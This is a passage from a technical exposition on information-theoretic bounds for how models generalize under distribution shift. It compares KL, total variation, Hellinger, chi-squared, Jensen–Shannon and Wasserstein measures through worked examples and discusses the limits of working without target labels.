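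The result doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but the noise it assumes would stop a large network from training. With a million parameters, the noise in each step has length $0.01\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=10$, while the gradient part has length at most 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, the noise moves each parameter by about 0.3, which would swamp the weights in a layer with 1,000 inputs, since these usually start at around 0.03. If the developer cuts the noise until it is only as long as the gradient part, the leak grows to about 347,000 nats per step and the bound is 59, for a loss that can't exceed 1.

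Much of this trouble comes from counting information about the whole sample. Wu and colleagues' main theorem needs only $I(W;Z_i)$, and a full gradient is an average over $n$ examples, so one example contributes at most $K/n$ to it. Because the examples are independent, $I(W;Z_i)$ is at most the information the model carries about $Z_i$ for someone who already knows the others. Repeating the entropy argument with $K/n$ in place of $K$ gives, after $T$ steps,

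$$I(W;Z_i)\le\frac{T\eta^2K^2}{2n^2s^2}.$$

This combines the two routes, because stability limits one example's effect on each step and noise hides that effect. The table shows both calculations for the million-parameter network without distribution shift.

| Noise per parameter | Length of the noise in one step | Bound from whole-sample information | Bound from per-example information |
|---|---|---|---|
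| 0.01 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.0003 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 59 | 0.32 |

At a noise level of 0.0001, noise moves each parameter by about 0.003 over the whole run, a tenth of the usual starting size, so a network could plausibly learn. However, every step has to process all 50,000 examples, and 1,000 clipped steps may not fit the data well, in which case the training loss would stay high and a small generalization gap would be of little use.

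Liu and colleagues study the version that uses a single example per step, which needs less computation. An example then adds to the learning term only at the steps that use it. If 1,000 steps use 1,000 different examples out of 50,000, each of those contributes at most 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, so the average is at most 0.01. After one full pass through the data, it is at most 0.5. Their theorem also includes an alternative expression that keeps the term below 1 however long training continues, but it is smaller than the first only once an example's contribution reaches about 0.89. For a loss between 0 and 1, the alternative rarely makes an uninformative bound useful. The shift enters as a separate term, the total variation between $P$ and $Q$.

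### Conditional mutual information and the broken symmetry

Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou found another way to avoid infinite mutual information. They draw $2n$ examples from $P$ and arrange them in $n$ pairs $Z_i^{\pm}$. For each pair, a fair coin $R_i$ decides which example goes into the training sample. Conditional mutual information, $I(W;R_1,\dots,R_n\mid Z_1^\pm,\dots,Z_n^\pm)$, measures how much the trained model $W$ reveals about the coin flips to someone who can see all the pairs. It is always finite because it is at most $n\ln2$ nats, the entropy of $n$ fair coin flips.

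For a loss between 0 and 1, the same-distribution gap is at most $\sqrt{2I/n}$, where $I$ is this conditional information. The constant is twice that of the ordinary bound, so for a choice among 1,000 classifiers with 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.037 instead of 0.019. The conditional version gives a smaller bound only when the conditional information is less than a quarter of the ordinary mutual information. Liu and colleagues state the same condition for the per-example forms.

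The proof compares the model's losses on the two examples in each pair. If the model carries no information about a coin, the training example and the left-out example are interchangeable, and the expected difference in loss is zero. Under shift, the left-out example would have to come from $Q$, and the two would no longer be interchangeable. Suppose a developer fixes a classifier before seeing any data, and it misclassifies 5% of source examples and 15% of target examples. The classifier carries no information about any coin, so its conditional mutual information is zero, but the gap is 10 percentage points.

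Liu and colleagues therefore split the gap first and use the coins only for the part without shift. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound with KL-based information is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_Q(W)-\hat R_S(W)\big]\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\,I(W;R_i\mid Z_i^\pm)}.$$

In the fixed-classifier example, the probability of an error differs by 0.10 between the two distributions, so the total variation is at least 0.10 and the first term covers the whole gap.

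### What unlabelled target data add

Many adaptation algorithms train on $m$ unlabelled target inputs $X'_1,\dots,X'_m$ as well as the labelled source sample. For this case, Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, prove that

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[R_Q(W)-\hat R_S(W)\big]\Big|\le r\sqrt{2D(P\|Q)}+\frac{r\sqrt2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\sqrt{J_{ij}}.$$

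Here $J_{ij}$ is the mutual information between the model and the source example $Z_i$ with $X'_j$ fixed, and the expectation averages over the value of $X'_j$. The sum covers every pair of a source example and a target input. The loss must be subgaussian under the target for each value of $X'_j$. Wang and Mao argue that earlier bounds do not capture how the model depends on the unlabelled data, and that more source and target data will shrink the learning term in their bound.

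The chain rule gives reason to doubt that the unlabelled data help in this way. Since $Z_i$ and $X'_j$ are independent,

$$I(W;Z_i\mid X'_j)=I(W;Z_i)+I(Z_i;X'_j\mid W)\ge I(W;Z_i).$$

Conditioning on a target input never reduces the information the model carries about a source example, and can increase it. Suppose the source example and the target input are each a coin flip, and the model stores only whether they match. The model alone carries no information about the source flip, but combined with the target flip it determines the source flip exactly. Wang and Mao argue informally that the extra term, $I(Z_i;X'_j\mid W)$, should vanish as both samples grow. Even if it does, the conditional information only falls to $I(W;Z_i)$, which was already available without conditioning.

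In an appendix, Wang and Mao accept the inequality but call the two bounds incomparable, because theirs averages over $X'_j$ outside the square root. This is correct, and their learning term can be smaller. Suppose there is one unlabelled input, and 1% of its possible values make the algorithm store 1 nat about $Z_i$, while the rest make it store nothing. If the model reveals which case occurred, then $I(W;Z_i)=0.01$, and with $r=1/2$ its contribution is 0.07. Wang and Mao's form gives 0.007. But this reduction requires a single target input to have a large effect on what the model stores. If there are 1,000 unlabelled inputs and only one has this effect, averaging over $j$ gives about 0.07 again.

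Both bounds have the same shift term. It contains the full $D(P\|Q)$, including any change in the labels given the inputs, and collecting more unlabelled data doesn't reduce it.

Wang and Mao's version for noisy gradient descent depends on $n$ but not explicitly on $m$. It still improves on the whole-sample calculation by replacing the maximum gradient length $K$ with the typical distance between the gradient on the training batch and the average gradient over the source distribution. If that distance were 0.1 instead of 1, the 0.07 in the earlier example would fall to 0.007. Estimating the distance requires source data that the model has not trained on.

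Unlabelled data can still help by changing the model. Wang and Mao trained networks on upright handwritten digits and tested them on digits rotated by 15 to 75 degrees. Training on source data alone gave an average accuracy of 58.4%. An existing method that uses unlabelled target images to make the network represent the two domains more similarly reached 86.4%. Adding a penalty on the gradient's length, motivated by their learning term, raised this to 91.2%. The same penalty without target data gave 61.2%. Most of the improvement came from aligning the domains, which is aimed at the shift. These accuracies are somewhat optimistic because the experimenters chose among training checkpoints by accuracy on labelled target data.

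### Tighter bounds from 2026

Two papers from 2026 tighten the learning term for the case without shift, so a user would have to add the source-to-target gap to either result. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) improves the bounds on the probability of a large generalization gap. Its method recovers Xu and Raginsky's average bound only up to a constant factor, so it does not lower the 0.07.

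Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, obtain numerically smaller bounds for ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), without adding noise to the actual training. Their proof compares the trained model with an imaginary, perturbed copy that carries less information about the sample. The comparison adds a term for how much the perturbation changes the loss, and this term is small where the loss is flat. Unlike earlier proofs of this type, theirs lets the perturbation depend on the training data and the final weights.

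The same technique links information to stability. On some convex problems, earlier information bounds for gradient descent do not shrink as $n$ grows, although stability arguments show that the gap falls like $1/\sqrt n$. Peng and colleagues recover this rate by comparing each model with its average over redraws of one example. In the logistic example, their inequality bounds the gap by 0.004, twice the bound from the direct stability argument.

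For ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, their bound was only a few percent above the measured gap in a capped cross-entropy loss. To evaluate it, they needed the gradient and curvature of the source risk, which they estimated from held-out validation images. But a developer who has held-out source images doesn't need a learning term, so the result is more useful for explaining why these networks generalize than for certifying one of them.

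## Choosing how to measure the shift

The source-to-target gap remains no matter how a developer bounds the learning term, and it made up most of the bound in nearly every shifted example so far. KL divergence is one way to bound this gap. Other measures stay finite where KL is infinite, or give a smaller value for the same shift, but each needs its own assumption about the loss. The measures are easiest to compare for one fixed model $w$, because it has no learning term.

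### Definitions and bounds

Total variation, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (Agrawal and Horel, 2020) uses a version twice as large, so it helps to check a paper's definition before copying a constant from it.

The $f$-divergences average a convex function $f$ of the probability ratio, with $f(1)=0$:

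$$D_f(P\|Q)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\,f\!\left(\frac{P(Z)}{Q(Z)}\right).$$

If $P$ gives probability $p_0$ to examples that are impossible under $Q$, the divergence gains an extra term, $p_0$ times the limit of $f(x)/x$ as $x$ grows. For KL, with $f(x)=x\ln x$, this limit is infinite. For squared Hellinger, with $f(x)=(\sqrt x-1)^2$, it is 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also stays finite because it compares each distribution with their equal mixture $M=(P+Q)/2$.

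The table gives each measure's upper bound on $|R_Q(w)-R_P(w)|$, mostly as listed by Liu and colleagues. The last column shows when the bound is infinite or, for an error rate, when it reaches 1.

| Measure | Definition (discrete case) | Limit on the gap | Condition on the loss | Infinite or vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\frac12\sum\lvert P-Q\rvert$ | $(b-a)\,\mathrm{TV}$ | lies in $[a,b]$ | vacuous only if $P$ and $Q$ share no examples |
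| KL, source to target | $\sum P\ln\frac PQ$ | $\sqrt{2r^2D(P\Vert Q)}$ | subgaussian under $Q$ | infinite if $Q$ lacks some source cases; vacuous from 2 nats |
| KL, target to source | $\sum Q\ln\frac QP$ | $\sqrt{2r^2D(Q\Vert P)}$ | subgaussian under $P$ | infinite if $Q$ has new cases; vacuous from 2 nats |
| Chi-squared | $\sum\frac{(P-Q)^2}{Q}$ | $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q(\ell)\,\chi^2(P\Vert Q)}$ | finite variance under $Q$ | infinite whenever $D(P\Vert Q)$ is, and sometimes otherwise; vacuous from 4 if only the range is known |
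| Squared Hellinger | $\sum(\sqrt P-\sqrt Q)^2$ | $(b-a)\sqrt{H^2}$ | lies in $[a,b]$ | never infinite; vacuous from 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\frac12D(P\Vert M)+\frac12D(Q\Vert M)$ | $(b-a)\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JS}}$ | lies in $[a,b]$ | never infinite; vacuous from 0.5 |
| Wasserstein | least average distance moved | $L_Z\,W_1(P,Q)$ | $L_Z$-Lipschitz in the example | infinite only for very heavy tails; can exceed 1 if mass moves far |

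Both KL rows come from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, with $P$ and $Q$ swapped. The swap moves the condition on the loss from the target to the source, where the developer at least has data to check it. For bounded losses the condition holds under both distributions, so Wang and Mao take the smaller of the two divergences.

The chi-squared row follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$R_P(w)-R_Q(w)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\Big[\big(\ell(w,Z)-R_Q(w)\big)\Big(\tfrac{P(Z)}{Q(Z)}-1\Big)\Big]\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q(\ell)\,\chi^2(P\|Q)}.$$

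It can be swapped too, giving a bound with $\chi^2(Q\|P)$ and the variance of the loss under the source.

### When only frequencies change

In the simplest of Liu and colleagues' examples, $Z$ is either 0 or 1, and it equals 1 with probability 0.3 under the source and 0.1 under the target. A model that always predicts 0.3 has a risk, under squared error, of 0.21 on the source and 0.13 on the target, so the true change is $-0.08$. The table gives the limits for this shift and for one that raises the probability to 0.5, assuming only that the loss lies between 0 and 1.

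| Measure | Target probability 0.1 | Target probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| KL, target to source | 0.241 | 0.209 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.255 | 0.205 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.257 | 0.205 |
| KL, source to target | 0.277 | 0.203 |
| Chi-squared | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Size of the true change | 0.080 | 0.080 |

The ranking of the $f$-divergences changes between the columns, with chi-squared the worst in the first and tied with total variation for best in the second. Liu and colleagues find a similar reversal when the model is the average of the training sample, a choice that adds a learning term to the bound. They also set the source probability at 0.6 and let the target probability fall towards zero. When the target probability reaches 0.01, the shift alone contributes 1.02 to the KL bound and 0.59 to the total variation bound.

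Total variation gives the smallest bound that holds for every loss between 0 and 1. If the loss is 1 on the event whose probability differs most between $P$ and $Q$, and 0 elsewhere, the gap is exactly $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, so any smaller bound would fail for this loss. For the change in pneumonia prevalence from 34.2% to 1.2%, the total variation bound is 33 percentage points, compared with 66 for KL.

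But even total variation gives 0.2 for a true change of 0.08. This model's loss takes only the values 0.09 and 0.49, so multiplying by its actual range gives $0.4\times0.2=0.08$, which is exact. Chi-squared is also exact if it uses the actual variance, since the loss has a standard deviation of 0.12 under the target and $0.12\times0.667=0.08$. In this example, knowledge of the loss matters more than the choice of divergence.

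### New cases and changed labels

Now suppose that 95% of target cases come from the source distribution and 5% are of a kind the source never produced. Then $D(Q\|P)$ is infinite, but $D(P\|Q)$ is only $\ln(1/0.95)=0.051$ nats, because every source case still occurs almost as often as before, and the resulting limit is 0.16. Total variation gives 0.05, which is right because at worst the model gets all the new cases wrong. The hospital that trained on children and adults but deployed only on adults had the opposite problem, with $D(P\|Q)$ infinite and $D(Q\|P)$ finite.

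The KL divergence can be infinite in both directions. Wu and colleagues point out that this happens when the input determines the label and the source and target use different rules. Suppose a hospital revises its criteria and 1% of images get a different label. For those images, the label given by either set of criteria is impossible under the other, so both KL divergences are infinite, even though the total variation is exactly 0.01 and the error rate can change by at most one percentage point.

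Jose and Simeone designed their bound for such cases. They compare both distributions with a mixture $R=\alpha_1P+(1-\alpha_1)Q$, which contains every source case and every target case, and combine the two divergences into

$$J=\alpha_2D(Q\|R)+(1-\alpha_2)D(P\|R).$$

The user chooses the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ between 0 and 1. The proof goes from $Q$ to $R$ and then from $R$ to $P$, using a change-of-measure inequality for each step, and arrives at

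$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_Q(W)-\hat R_S(W)\big]\le\frac rn\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\frac{2\big(J+(1-\alpha_2)I(W;Z_i)\big)}{\alpha_2(1-\alpha_2)}}.$$

With both weights at one half and an error rate as the loss, each root becomes $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JS}+I(W;Z_i)}$. The coefficient of the learning term $I(W;Z_i)$ is twice that in the KL version, where the root is $\sqrt{(I(W;Z_i)+D(P\|Q))/2}$. The shift term is always finite, but it can reach $\sqrt{2\ln2}\approx1.18$, and a bound above 1 is useless for an error rate. When 1% of the labels change, the shift term is 0.118, nearly twelve times the total variation limit.

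Jose and Simeone test the bound on estimating a mean. Their source produces 0 with probability 0.48 and otherwise 1, while their target produces only 1 and 2, so $D(P\|Q)$ is infinite. They report that their bound is smaller than Wu and colleagues' total variation bound. However, Wu and colleagues' published constant is twice the largest loss, and the range of the loss is enough. If the target produces 1 with probability 0.52 and source data are unlimited, the Jensen–Shannon limit is 3.26 and Wu and colleagues' constant gives 3.84, but the sharp constant gives 1.92. (The true gap is 0.92.)

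Jensen–Shannon divergence is more useful when the loss is unbounded, because total variation then gives no bound and KL may be infinite. The Jensen–Shannon bound requires the loss to be subgaussian under the mixture $R$. This condition depends on the target as well as the source, so it can't be verified from source data alone.

### Small movements

Suppose every source example sits at the point 0 and every target example at 0.01. The two distributions share no examples, so KL is infinite in both directions, total variation is 1 and Jensen–Shannon gives 1.18. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01. A shift of that size added at most 0.037 to the bound in the logistic example.

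The other measures are also valid for this shift. A classifier with a threshold at 0.005 could go from making no errors to getting every example wrong, so a limit of 1 is correct for the error rate. The Wasserstein bound does not apply to this classifier's 0-1 loss, which jumps at the threshold and so is not Lipschitz in the input. A user who needs to bound the error rate can do so through the logistic loss, as before.

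The distance between examples must also account for their labels. In the logistic example, flipping a label changes the loss by at most 3.7, so a flip can count as one unit of distance. If the target also flips 2% of labels, the bound grows by 0.074. Under a cruder rule that puts any two different examples one unit apart, every loss in $[0,1]$ is 1-Lipschitz and Wasserstein distance equals total variation. With an ordinary distance, Wasserstein distance can be much larger than total variation. For instance, if the 5% of new cases in the earlier example lie 10 units from anything in the source, it is at least 0.5.

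Whether Wasserstein beats KL depends on the tails under the target. Wu and colleagues use a result of Sergey Bobkov and Friedrich Götze: if every loss that is $L_Z$-Lipschitz in the example is subgaussian with parameter $r$ under $Q$, then

$$L_Z\,W_1(P,Q)\le\sqrt{2r^2D(P\|Q)}.$$

Under that assumption, the Wasserstein bound on the source-to-target gap is never larger than the KL bound. The two are equal when the source and target are unit-variance normal distributions with different means and the loss is 1-Lipschitz.

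### Moving the target to the source in two stages

Real shifts can change frequencies and move values at the same time, and one measure may handle only one of these well. Liu and colleagues put an intermediate distribution $\eta$ between source and target. For a fixed model the idea takes one line:

$$R_Q(w)-R_P(w)=\big[R_Q(w)-R_\eta(w)\big]+\big[R_\eta(w)-R_P(w)\big]\le\sqrt{2r^2D(\eta\|Q)}+L_Z\,W_1(\eta,P).$$

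The first stage changes how often target examples occur, and the second moves them to where the source examples are. The user may choose any $\eta$, ideally the one with the lowest total.

Suppose source examples sit at 0 with probability 0.7 and at 10 with probability 0.3. In the target, a recalibrated instrument adds 0.01 to every value, and the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1 and change by at most 1 per unit of distance. KL is infinite, total variation is 1, and the Wasserstein distance is about 2 because a fifth of the mass must move about 10 units, so each measure gives a vacuous bound on its own. Now let $\eta$ have the target's positions and the source's probabilities. The first stage, where only the probabilities differ, contributes 0.277, as in the Bernoulli example, and the second, where only the positions differ, contributes 0.01. The total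 is 0.287, or 0.21 if the first stage uses total variation instead of KL.

The general theorem also covers the learning term. With $P_W$ as the reference distribution for the model, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_Q(W)-\hat R_S(W)\big]\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\inf_\eta\Big\{\sup_{g\in\Gamma}\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_{W,Z_i}}g-\mathbb{E}_\eta g\big)+\inf_{t>0}\frac{D_f(\eta\|P_W\otimes Q)+\psi(t)}{t}\Big\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a joint distribution of model and example, and $\Gamma$ is a class of functions that contains $R_Q(w)-\ell(w,z)$. The supremum over $\Gamma$ is an integral probability metric, the largest difference in mean for any function in the class. The function $\psi$ limits the tail of the loss, as $t^2r^2/2$ did in the derivation of the KL bound, and must suit the chosen $f$.

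The known bounds each use only one of the two stages. If $\eta=P_{W,Z_i}$, the first term is zero, and using KL in the second with a subgaussian loss gives Wu and colleagues' theorem. If $\eta=P_W\otimes Q$, the second term is zero, and the first gives the Wasserstein bound when $\Gamma$ contains Lipschitz functions and the total variation bound when it contains bounded functions. For Lipschitz or bounded losses, Liu and colleagues show that $\Gamma$ need only contain the loss itself, which avoids a factor of two. The two-stage construction comes from *(f,Γ)-Divergences* (2020), which defines divergences that interpolate between f-divergences and integral probability metrics by restricting the functions in a Donsker–Varadhan-type formula.

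### Many small shifts add up

Suppose an example has 400 independent features, each normal with standard deviation 1, and every mean is 0.1 higher in the target distribution. Each small shift adds only $0.1^2/2=0.005$ nats to the KL divergence, but the total is 2 nats, which brings the square-root bound for an error rate to 1.

The shift is large for a model that uses all the features. If we put a threshold on their sum, halfway between the source and target averages, the sum exceeds it in 16% of source cases and 84% of target cases. A model that errs exactly when the sum exceeds the threshold has an error rate 68 percentage points higher on the target, which equals the total variation. Squared Hellinger limits the increase to 0.89. Chi-squared gives a much looser limit of 3.7, because $1+\chi^2$ multiplies across independent features and $\chi^2$ reaches 53.6.

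Another inequality keeps the KL limit below 1. Wang and Mao combine the usual square root with a result of Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\min\Big\{\sqrt{D(P\|Q)/2},\ \sqrt{1-e^{-D(P\|Q)}}\Big\}.$$

The second expression is smaller once the divergence exceeds about 1.6 nats. At 2 nats it gives 0.93, so the bound is no longer vacuous, but it is hardly useful.

A bound that compares the distributions of full chest X-rays will be too loose to be useful, whichever inequality it uses. Zech and colleagues' network for identifying the hospital an X-ray came from was almost always right, so the total variation between Mount Sinai's images and the NIH's is at least 0.999. Some bounded loss therefore changes by nearly its whole range between the two hospitals. The pneumonia classifier's own loss may change much less, and a useful bound has to take advantage of that smaller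 change.

One way is to measure the shift only in what the model uses. If a model in the 400-feature example uses only one feature, and the label given that feature does not change, the relevant divergence is 0.005 nats and the limit is 0.05. Wang and Mao state that, for models that first map the input to a representation, the divergence between the two joint distributions of representation and label can replace the full divergence. Because this divergence includes the labels, it can be large even when the representations are distributed similarly.

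### Why KL is still in use

Total variation gives the smallest limit for bounded losses, but it can be hard to calculate. KL has an exact chain rule, which earlier separated inputs from labels and put the learning and shift terms under one root. The corresponding rule for total variation is only an inequality. In the 400-feature example, each feature has a total variation of 0.04. Adding these gives a limit of 16, while KL gives a limit of 1 and the true total variation is 0.68. It is often better to add the KL contributions and then convert the sum to a limit on total variation, as Liu and colleagues do for the learning term in noisy gradient descent.

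KL also works for unbounded losses. Suppose the loss is normal with standard deviation 1 under the source, and under the target it is 100 higher in 1% of cases. The mean loss rises by 1, but total variation and squared Hellinger are both only about 0.01. $D(Q\|P)$ is about 50 nats, because losses near 100 are almost impossible under the source. The resulting bound on the rise in mean loss is 10, which is loose but valid.

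Agrawal and Horel prove a general version of this. When $f(x)/x$ has a finite limit as $x \to \infty$, as for Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon, the loss must be bounded for a vanishing divergence to guarantee that the means converge. When the limit is infinite, it is enough for the loss to have light tails, and how light depends on $f$. For KL, the loss must have finite exponential moments, while for chi-squared it only needs finite variance.

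Chi-squared divergence can give a tighter bound than KL divergence even when both apply. Liu and colleagues estimate a normal mean by squared error, with variance 1 in the source and 2 in the target. With unlimited training data, the true gap is 1, the chi-squared bound is 1.11 and the KL bound is 1.24. But chi-squared divergence can be infinite even when KL divergence is small, as happens here if the variances are swapped and $D(P\|Q)$ is only 0.15 nats.

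### Using the source error as well

These bounds all add the same amount to the source risk, whether that risk is 1% or 50%. In *Integral Probability Boundaries*, Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026) argue that adding a fixed amount makes the bound loose when the source risk is near its extremes. They replace the fixed amount with a curve that gives the highest possible target risk for each source risk.

In their example, three groups make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the source and 40%, 20% and 40% of the target. The error rate within each group stays the same. Total variation is 0.3, so for a model with a 1% source error it only guarantees a target error of at most 31%. The true worst case is 4%, which occurs when all the errors are in the group whose share grows by the largest factor, here from 10% to 40%. At a source error of 50%, the true worst case is 71% and the total variation bound is 80%.

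The swapped chi-squared bound gets part of this benefit, because a model that is rarely wrong has a loss with small variance. At a 1% source error, the bound limits the target error to about 11%. It is tighter than the total variation bound, despite the earlier optimality argument, because it uses the source error as well as the range of the loss.

For arbitrary losses in $[0,1]$, Kulynych and Asoodeh show that the curve is the ROC curve of the best test for telling target examples from source examples. To draw it, a user must know the probability ratios or estimate the curve from samples. For Lipschitz losses with no other restriction, the curve gives no extra information, because adding a constant to such a loss changes its source risk but not the gap.

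The choice for a particular problem depends on both the shift and the loss:

| Shift | Loss | Measure to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Class or group frequencies change | Error rate or other bounded loss | Total variation; the curve if the source error is low |
| The target contains wholly new cases | Bounded | Total variation |
| Some inputs get different labels | Bounded | Total variation |
| Values move slightly, as after recalibration | Lipschitz | Wasserstein distance |
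| Frequencies change and values move | Bounded and Lipschitz | Two stages, with total variation or KL first and Wasserstein second |
| Many independent features shift a little | Bounded | Squared Hellinger, or KL converted to total variation |
| Probability ratios change but no new cases appear | Unbounded, subgaussian under the source | KL from target to source |
| Probability ratios change moderately | Heavy-tailed with finite variance | Chi-squared |
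| Source and target each have cases the other lacks | Unbounded, subgaussian under the mixture | Jensen–Shannon |

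## What cannot be known without target labels

Most of the measures in the last section compare joint distributions of inputs and labels, but developers often have target inputs without labels. The KL divergence from target to source splits into an input part and a label part, just as the reverse divergence did earlier:

$$D(Q\|P)=D(Q_X\|P_X)+\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\,D\big(Q_{Y|X}\|P_{Y|X}\big).$$

For an error rate, the source-to-target gap is at most the square root of half this sum. Unlabelled samples can be used to estimate the input part, with some sampling error, but not the label part. If two possible targets have the same inputs but different labels, an unlabelled sample has the same distribution under both, so no calculation on it can distinguish them, however large the sample is.

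Using the source model to pseudo-label the target inputs doesn't solve this problem. The pseudo-labels follow the source's rule, so the label part looks close to zero whatever the true labels are. Wang and Mao point out that if the pseudo-labels give zero probability to a label that does occur, the label part is actually infinite, even when the inputs match perfectly.

### One set of data, two error rates

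Suppose the input is whether an X-ray shows a shadow, with $X=1$ if it does. In the source, half the patients are ill ($Y=1$), and a shadow appears in 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. A classifier predicts illness exactly when $X=1$, so its source error is 20%. At the target hospital, 84% of the unlabelled images show a shadow.

Under label shift, 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy patients still have a shadow. For 84% of all patients to have one, the share $\pi$ of ill patients must satisfy $0.9\pi+0.3(1-\pi)=0.84$, which gives $\pi=0.9$. The classifier's error is then $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.3=12\%$. Under covariate shift, the probability of illness is still 75% with a shadow and 12.5% without, so the error is $0.84\times0.25+0.16\times0.125=23\%$.

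| Quantity at the target | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share ill among images with a shadow | 96% | 75% |
| Share ill among images without one | 56% | 12.5% |
| Error of the classifier | 12% | 23% |
| Error of always predicting illness | 10% | 35% |
| Input part of the KL divergence (nats) | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| Label part (nats) | 0.232 | 0 |

The error has either fallen by 8 points or risen by 3, and we could not tell which by collecting more unlabelled images. We also cannot tell which classifier is better, because always predicting illness is slightly better under label shift but much worse under covariate shift. If neither assumption holds, the error could be anything from 0 to 100%.

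Unlabelled data can sometimes refute label shift. In this example, the share of images with a shadow must be between 30% and 90% under label shift, so a share of 95% would rule it out. Covariate shift is compatible with any distribution of inputs, so unlabelled data cannot refute it.

Suppose a developer knows the source distribution and the target input distribution exactly and makes some assumption about the shift. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that the two distributions and the assumption determine the target error of every classifier if and only if they determine $Q_{Y|X}$. The "if" half is immediate. For the other half, suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and two candidates for $Q_{Y|X}$ remain possible. Take the classifier that predicts 0 wherever label 1 is more likely under the first candidate than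 under the second, and 1 wherever it is less likely. Each of these predictions is wrong more often under the first candidate, so the classifier's error has two possible values.

Garg and colleagues illustrate their result with two normal distributions and state that every classifier has different errors under covariate shift and label shift. Their proof has a sign error. The two terms in the difference between the errors have opposite signs, and they cancel for some threshold classifier, which therefore has the same error under both shifts. The general result is unaffected because it allows such classifiers.

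### The joint error as a substitute

The usual way to avoid the label part is to replace it with the joint error, which already appeared in the first domain adaptation bounds:

$$\lambda=\min_{w'}\big[R_P(w')+R_Q(w')\big].$$

Wang and Mao prove that

$$R_Q(w)-R_P(w)\le\sqrt{2r^2D(Q_X\|P_X)}+\lambda.$$

The loss must be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, as the 0-1 loss does, and the loss between any two models' predictions must be subgaussian with parameter $r$ on source inputs. The proof goes through the model $w^*$ that attains the minimum. Write $\Delta_Q(w,w^*)$ for the expected loss between the predictions of $w$ and $w^*$ on target inputs, and $\Delta_P$ for the same on source inputs. Then

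$$\begin{aligned}R_Q(w)&\le R_Q(w^*)+\Delta_Q(w,w^*)\\&\le R_Q(w^*)+\Delta_P(w,w^*)+\sqrt{2r^2D(Q_X\|P_X)}\\&\le R_Q(w^*)+R_P(w^*)+R_P(w)+\sqrt{2r^2D(Q_X\|P_X)}.\end{aligned}$$

The first and last steps use the triangle inequality. The middle step is the Donsker–Varadhan argument, which needs only the divergence between the input distributions because the disagreement between two models doesn't involve the true labels.

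The earlier bound of Ben-David and colleagues has the same structure, for the 0-1 loss. In place of the square root it has the largest change, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, in how often the two disagree:

$$R_Q(w)\le R_P(w)+\sup_{w',w''}\big|Q_X(w'\ne w'')-P_X(w'\ne w'')\big|+\lambda.$$

Here $w'\ne w''$ means the two classifiers give different predictions. Many papers write the middle term as half of the "$\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence", which is defined with a factor of two.

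In the X-ray example, if the class contains all four rules for predicting illness from the finding, the square root is 0.26 and the disagreement term is 0.24. The joint error is 0.32 under label shift and 0.43 under covariate shift, so it depends on the missing labels, as the label part did. With the disagreement term, the bound on the target error is 76% under label shift and 87% under covariate shift, while the true errors are 12% and 23%.

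Much of this slack comes from label noise. Every rule gets at least 20% of source cases wrong, and the joint error includes those mistakes even though they have nothing to do with the shift. Under covariate shift the full KL bound is much tighter, at 46%, because its label term is zero.

The joint error does better than the label part of the KL divergence when inputs determine labels. In the earlier example, a hospital revised its criteria and so changed 1% of its labels. The label part of the KL divergence is then infinite, but the joint error is at most 0.01 if the class contains the old rule. Since the inputs haven't changed, the bound limits the increase in error to one percentage point, which is the best possible limit.

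Nobody can compute the joint error $\lambda$ without target labels, because it includes the target risk of $w^*$. The smallest source risk in the class is a lower bound on $\lambda$, but source data give no upper bound. A developer who knew $w^*$ and knew that $\lambda$ was small could simply deploy $w^*$, whose target risk is at most $\lambda$.

Wang and Mao suggest that a large enough class may bring the joint error down to zero. This works only if the labels cooperate. When inputs determine labels, a class containing every possible classifier has a joint error of

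$$\lambda=\sum_{x:\,f_P(x)\ne f_Q(x)}\min\{P_X(x),Q_X(x)\},$$

where $f_P$ and $f_Q$ are the source and target labelling rules. This is the probability that the two input distributions share on cases where the rules disagree, and unlabelled data cannot show where that is. With Ben-David and colleagues' bound, a larger class also increases the disagreement term.

Aligning the two domains' representations can also fail in a way that can't be detected without target labels. Suppose half the cases in each domain are positive, and a network maps the target's positive cases onto the source's negative ones and the target's negative cases onto the source's positive ones. The two domains' representations then have the same distribution, and a classifier on top of them can be perfect on the source while getting every target case wrong. Without target labels, a developer couldn't distinguish this network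 from one that matched the classes correctly. Alignment raised accuracy on the rotated digits described earlier, but the experimenters needed target labels to measure the gain.

### Two worlds with the same data

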